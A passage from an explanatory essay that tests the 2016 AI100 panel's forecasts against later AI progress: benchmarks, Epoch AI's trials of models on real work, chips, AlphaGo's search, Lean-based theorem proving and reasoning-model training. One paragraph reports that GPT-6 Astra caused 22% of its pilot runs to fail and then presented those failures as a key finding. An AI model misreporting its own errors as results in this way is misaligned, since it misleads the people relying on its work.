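OpenAI also compared its models with specialised ones on computer benchmarks. At building a protein around a required structural feature, an internal research model succeeded with 43.7% of its designs and RFdiffusion with 27.8%, while GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion. At predicting how small molecules attach to proteins, GPT-6.2 scored 93% and DiffDock-L, a specialised model, scored 50%. oaoage noted that the models may have memorised parts of some benchmarks and that they remain weak at predicting a whole protein's structure from its sequence.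 Researchers also still have to check the stability, biological effects and safety of a protein that binds before it can become a drug.

These results make the panel's general statement out of date, because a model that was not built for any particular science did a substantial part of a specialist tool's job. But the first laboratory experiment still relied on specialised networks, which did need careful construction. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that biologists now acknowledge using language models almost as often as specialised AI tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. They use the language models for tasks such as reading the literature, writing and coding.

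General models are less reliable at ordinary office work than their benchmark scores suggest. The research group Epoch AI tested six of them on tasks from its own work, such as planning research and designing graphics, and graded them by the standards it applies to employees. In the October 2026 results, reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led, meeting an average of 65% of the requirements. Epoch would hand a task over to a model only if it met 100% of them, because otherwise a person would have to find and fix the mistakes.

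Some of the mistakes showed seriously poor judgement. In a pilot experiment on other AI models, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about those models. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart even though it had many examples of Epoch's style. The models did better on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try.

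The overall result was the same for newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported in November that none of the six models in that round met the employee standard, not even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's index of many benchmarks. One small research organisation's tasks cannot represent all office work, but the result shows that a model can have the highest combined benchmark score and still fall short in a particular job.

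The Remote Labor Index tests AI systems on a broader sample of work, using freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human judges compare each result with a paid professional's. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best system did at least as well as the professional on 2.5% of projects when the test launched, and Claude Fable 5 later did so on 15.8%. Part of the gain may come from the testers' upgrades to the software around the models.

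Whether any of this amounts to "general-purpose" AI depends on the definition. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick (2026), who writes about AI at work, defined it fairly narrowly as a system as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do on a computer. He judged Claude Fable 5.2 to be "almost" there, with gaps that are now harder to describe than simple errors. His definition leaves out physical work and dealing with other people, and therefore most complete jobs. The 2016 panel used a lower standard, contrasting general-purpose AI with systems built for one task. Today's language models meet that standard, even where their work still falls short of an employee's.

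### The hardware behind the growth

The AI100 panel thought neuromorphic chips might bring a "larger wave" of deep learning. In many of these chips, artificial neurons communicate through brief pulses and are otherwise inactive, which can save a lot of energy. The panel also hoped for gains from ending the strict separation of memory and processing found in ordinary computers.

The larger wave came without neuromorphic chips, which have grown but remain mostly research machines. Intel's Hala Point, announced in 2024, contains 1,152 chips and 1.15 billion artificial neurons. One obstacle is that these networks are hard to train with backpropagation, because each neuron either sends a pulse or does not, so a tiny change in a weight usually leaves the output exactly the same. Researchers get around this with smooth approximations. Another obstacle is that transformers consist largely of multiplications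 of large matrices, which other chips already do very well.

Graphics chips, already important for computer vision in 2016, accounted for most of the growth. Google also used its own tensor processing units (TPUs), which it had revealed in May 2016. A TPU passes intermediate results directly from one multiplier to the next, so it accesses memory less often. This reduces the inefficiency of separating memory from processing, without imitating nerve cells.

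The supply of such hardware is still growing quickly. Bogaart and colleagues reported that the AI computing capacity added worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023 it grew roughly sixfold. Broadcom, which produces Google's TPUs, doubled the computing power of its TPU shipments between its second and third fiscal quarters of 2026.

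## The expected return of older AI methods

The 2016 panel expected some traditional AI methods to return, and whether they have depends on how the forecast is read. The strong reading is that people would again write knowledge and logical rules into AI systems. A weaker reading is that AI systems would rely mainly on neural networks, which engineers would combine with older tools such as search procedures, program interpreters and proof checkers. Both readings can be tested against developments in game-playing, mathematics and the latest language models.

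### Go with and without search

AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016, combined neural networks with tree search, which game programs had used since the 1950s. Tree search explores possible moves, the replies to them, and the replies to those replies. A Go player often has more than 200 legal moves, so no computer can explore every sequence of moves.

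Silver and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, used two networks to narrow the search. The policy network gives each legal move a probability. It learned from about 30 million positions in games between strong human players, and predicted their next move correctly 57% of the time. The value network estimates who will win from a given position. The researchers trained it on positions from games played by a copy of the policy network, which they had improved by having it play against earlier versions of itself.

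During a game, AlphaGo ran thousands of simulations before each move. Each simulation started from the current position and repeatedly followed the move with the highest score:

score = Q + c × P × √(total visits) ÷ (1 + N)

Q is the move's average result so far, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. P is the policy network's probability, N is how often the search has already tried the move, and c is a constant. In this invented example, c is 1 and the search has run 100 simulations:

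| Move | Q | P | N | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.5 | 80 | 0.06 | 0.26 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.3 | 15 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.2 | 5 | 0.33 | 0.48 |

The next simulation tries C, which looks promising but has had few visits. When a simulation reached a new position, AlphaGo averaged the value network's estimate with the result of a quick play-out to the end of the game, and updated Q for every move along the way. After the simulations, it played the move with the most visits.

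AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind described in 2017, learned without human games. It started from random play, knowing only the rules, and used a single network for both move probabilities and position values. Search helped to train this network as well as to choose moves. After 1,600 simulations, the number of times the search had visited each move was usually a better guide to good moves than the network's probabilities, so training adjusted the network to match these visit counts. After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee.

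A larger version reached an Elo rating of 5,185. On this scale, a lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four. Without search, the same network scored 3,055, slightly below the 2015 version of AlphaGo that had beaten the European champion. Search therefore added more than 2,000 points, and the program became stronger than its predecessors without the human games. These results support the weak reading of the forecast and count against the strong one. But AlphaGo came before the forecast, and game-playing programs had never stopped using search, so AlphaGo illustrates what the panel had in mind rather than confirming its prediction.

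Later work reduced the hand-built part further. DeepMind's MuZero (2019) learned its own model of how a game unfolds, so its search no longer needed the rules, and it still matched the earlier programs at Go and chess. In 2024 DeepMind trained a transformer to play chess without search, and it reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2,895 in fast online games against people. Its training labels came from Stockfish, a conventional chess engine that relies on search. The network had learned to approximate the results of search, so it is weaker evidence for purely end-to-end learning than it first appears.

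### Theorem proving

AI100's 2016 panel partly blamed the decline of theorem proving on the difficulty of connecting symbols to the real world. Mathematics largely avoids this difficulty because its objects have exact definitions. There, the number of possible steps held theorem provers back, since most valid deductions from a set of assumptions do not help with the proof.

In a proof assistant such as Lean, the user writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms and earlier results. The kernel applies the same rules whether a person or a neural network wrote the proof, so a network can guess freely and the kernel will reject its invalid steps.

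The best evidence for the strong reading comes from geometry. DeepMind's AlphaGeometry (2024) contained a deduction engine that used mathematical rules written by people, for example about equal angles and points on a circle. When the engine could not find a proof, a language model added something to the diagram, such as the midpoint of a line, and the engine ran again. The engine alone solved 14 of 30 olympiad problems, and the combined system solved 25.

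AlphaProof, which DeepMind announced in July 2024, was more general. Its network takes the statement that remains to be proved and proposes a next step in Lean. Lean either rejects the step or returns what is left to prove, and a tree search similar to AlphaGo's selects which attempts to continue. The network then trains on the successful proofs. Since few formal problems existed, DeepMind used a language model to translate about a million natural-language problems into some 80 million Lean statements. Many translations were inaccurate, but a mistranslated problem can still be useful for training if Lean can check its proof.

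AlphaProof and an improved AlphaGeometry solved four of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, scoring 28 points out of 42, one point below the gold-medal threshold. People had to translate the problems into Lean first, and some solutions took up to three days, while contestants have nine hours. A year later, language models from OpenAI and DeepMind solved five of the six problems within the contest's time limits. They read the questions and wrote their proofs in ordinary language, without Lean or a geometry engine. The hand-written rules that had helped so much in early 2024 were no longer necessary for problems at this level.

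Formal checking has been more useful in research, where no answer key exists and few people can judge a difficult proof. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption in theoretical computer science. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any assignment of true and false satisfies every condition in a list, where a condition might be "x is true, or y is true, or z is false". Trying every assignment for n variables takes up to 2ⁿ attempts. Better algorithms reduce the exponent to a fraction of n, and the hypothesis was that this fraction cannot be made arbitrarily small. The refutation gives an algorithm whose exponent is a smaller and smaller fraction of n as n grows.

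The result came with a machine-checked Lean proof, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days, as Lance Fortnow (2026) reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. The AI supplied the mathematical ideas, and Lean confirmed that the steps were valid. Lean cannot check whether a formal statement means what its author intended, so people still have to check the definitions, such as what counts as one step of computation, but this is much less work than checking the whole proof. As recently as 2021, the second AI100 panel's report, *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms*, had listed independent mathematical discoveries among the open challenges.

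### Reasoning models

Reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out many intermediate steps before answering, also rely on checkable answers. OpenAI released the first well-known one, o1, in September 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek published a similar method in January 2025. Its model writes several answers to each problem, and a simple program rewards those whose final result is right. For programming tasks, the program runs the code against tests.

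Suppose the model writes eight answers and two are right. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average is 0.25. DeepSeek subtracts this average from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, here about 0.43. Each right answer then gets a weight of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58, so training makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight answers are right, or all are wrong, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. It therefore learns most from problems it can sometimes solve.

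Nobody labels the intermediate steps or writes rules for reasoning. In DeepSeek's experiment, training raised a model's accuracy on a 2024 American mathematics contest from 15.6% to 71.0%, and the model began to check its work and revisit earlier steps without being shown how. DeepSeek also tried tree search in the style of AlphaGo, but found that text has far too many possible continuations and that a good value network was hard to train. Reasoning models can explore alternatives within the text they write, without a separate search program. They are therefore a poor example of older methods returning, even on the weak reading.

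Longer reasoning uses more inference-time compute, the computing power a model uses to work out an answer. On the same contest, o1 solved 74% of problems with one attempt each and 83% when OpenAI took the most common of 64 answers. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord found that matching the gain from 100 times as much inference-time compute typically takes 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. This affects costs because a company pays for training once but for inference every time someone uses the model.

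Reinforcement learning could still grow quickly because it had started small. OpenAI used ten times as much computing power for reasoning training on o3 as on o1, four months after releasing o1, according to The Decoder's *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever*. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* cites Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that raising spending on this stage from $0.1 million to $1 million was enough for huge gains. Such increases cannot continue for long, because spending that grows tenfold every four months grows a thousandfold in a year. Ord expected that most later gains from this approach would have to come from longer, costlier answers.

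Tool use is better evidence for the weak reading. A reasoning model can write a short program, have an interpreter run it, and use the result in its next step. This helps because neural networks can make mistakes in long calculations that an interpreter performs exactly. A single line of Python does the five-digit sums that GPT-3 usually got wrong. In 2025 OpenAI reported that its o4-mini model solved 92.7% of the problems on that year's contest by itself and 99.5% with a Python interpreter.

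### What counts as a vindication

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of deep learning, had argued well before these models for hybrid systems, which combine deep learning with symbolic methods that manipulate explicit variables and rules. His *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018) listed ten problems with deep learning, including its need for large amounts of data, poor transfer to new situations and difficulty using existing knowledge, but he did not want to abandon it. In a 2025 essay, he claimed that o3 and xAI's Grok 4 had "accidentally vindicated" the hybrid approach, because they did better when they could run code.

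The claim is partly justified. Code manipulates symbols by exact rules, and Marcus had predicted that networks would need help with this kind of work. But nearly all software manipulates symbols this way, even in a pocket calculator. Marcus also hoped for systems with explicit knowledge of the world, whereas today's models acquire most of their knowledge from training and learn when to use a tool. Tool use therefore supports his argument about exact calculation more than his wider argument about knowledge.

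Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, drew the opposite conclusion from the field's history. In "The Bitter Lesson" (2019), he argued that general methods which benefit from more computing power eventually beat methods built on human expertise. AI100's *Does it appear “building in how we think” works* (2021) summarises his examples: chess and Go programs succeeded without game-specific strategies, statistical methods replaced linguistic ones in speech recognition, and learned features replaced hand-designed ones in computer vision. Sutton's two general methods were learning and search, so AlphaGo Zero fits his lesson and the weak reading of the panel's forecast equally well. The two sides disagree more about built-in knowledge than about search.

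Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and member of the 2016 panel, replied that AI's successes had all required a great deal of human ingenuity. One of his examples was the convolutional network, whose designers built in the assumption that a pattern can appear anywhere in an image. AI100 called this argument "something of a turnaround" for Brooks, who was known for trying to get intelligent behaviour from simple methods.

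Later vision research gives both Brooks and Sutton some support. In 2020 Google researchers cut images into small squares and fed them to a transformer, which lacks the convolutional network's built-in assumption. With about a million training images, convolutional networks did better. With hundreds of millions, the transformer matched or beat them. Built-in knowledge helped when data was scarce, as Brooks would expect, and mattered less as data grew, as Sutton would expect. Researchers still had to design the transformer, but that is different from writing down what it should know.

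The forecast has mostly failed so far on the strong reading. Hand-written rules helped for a time in geometry, but neither they nor Bayesian reasoning has returned to the centre of the field. The forecast has held up much better on the weak reading, because proof checkers and interpreters now handle work that demands exactness.

### How the later panels judged deep learning

The 2021 AI100 panel expected a larger change than has occurred. It wrote that the "recent dominance of deep learning may be coming to an end" and that neurosymbolic AI, which joins neural networks to symbolic methods, might bring the most progress over the next decade. Its example was Dr. Fill, a program that combined deep learning, classical AI and crossword-specific knowledge. Dr. Fill won the 2021 American Crossword Puzzle Tournament because of its speed, although it made more mistakes than the human champions.

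Unlike its predecessor, the 2021 panel explained which limits it meant. Chips were no longer improving at their old pace, large models used a lot of energy, and some problems had very little data. Only a few hundred heart-lung transplants had ever taken place, too few to train a network to predict their success. The panel also covered the two weaknesses that Section I of the 2016 report had left out. It warned that changing a single pixel could make a network misclassify a bus as a banana. In its notes on the earlier report, AI100 added that progress on explaining decisions had been slow, and that in many cases there seemed to be no meaningful justification for a learned system's decision.

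The panel was right that computing power could not keep growing at its earlier rate. The amount used in the largest training runs had been doubling roughly every three and a half months, which would multiply it about 145,000 times over five years. Growth slowed but remained fast enough for deep learning to become more dominant, and ChatGPT appeared 14 months after the report.

The 2026 panel, chaired by Michael Wooldridge of the University of Oxford, did not predict an end to this dominance. According to its first takeaway, as Smith lists it, scaling drove the chief advances in generative AI since 2021 but is "running into data and compute constraints", which shifts the frontier "toward reasoning and inference-time compute". The headline of Constantin (2026), *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*, is stronger, since it implies that scaling will have no way forward.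 The article itself is closer to the panel's wording. It says that new high-quality data is running short, that computing power for the largest models costs too much, and that the panel expects smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time for reasoning.

The compute available for a training run depends partly on what else a company could do with its chips. The news site Transformer reported an estimate by Josh You of Epoch AI that a training run of 10²⁷ calculations would need at least 200,000 graphics chips. OpenAI had about 500,000 at the time, and such a run would probably have occupied around half of them for three months, while OpenAI also needed chips to serve its users and run experiments.

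On 22 November, 12 days after the 2026 panel's report, OpenAI published a record of its models' pretraining loss on the company's own code. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts unseen text before any reasoning training. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown.

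The two findings can both be true because the 2026 panel described the supply and cost of what goes into training, while METR measured the result. Larger scale alone is unlikely to explain the acceleration. Under a simple scaling law, if computing power had been growing fourfold a year, a sevenfold faster proportional fall in the loss would require it to grow by 4⁷, or about 16,000 times, a year. Better algorithms or training data probably account for much of the change, which fits the panel's expectation of smarter algorithms. But the figures also show that pretraining was still improving rapidly while attention had shifted to reasoning. They cover less than a year of faster progress at one company, and only on code, which is more regular than most writing.
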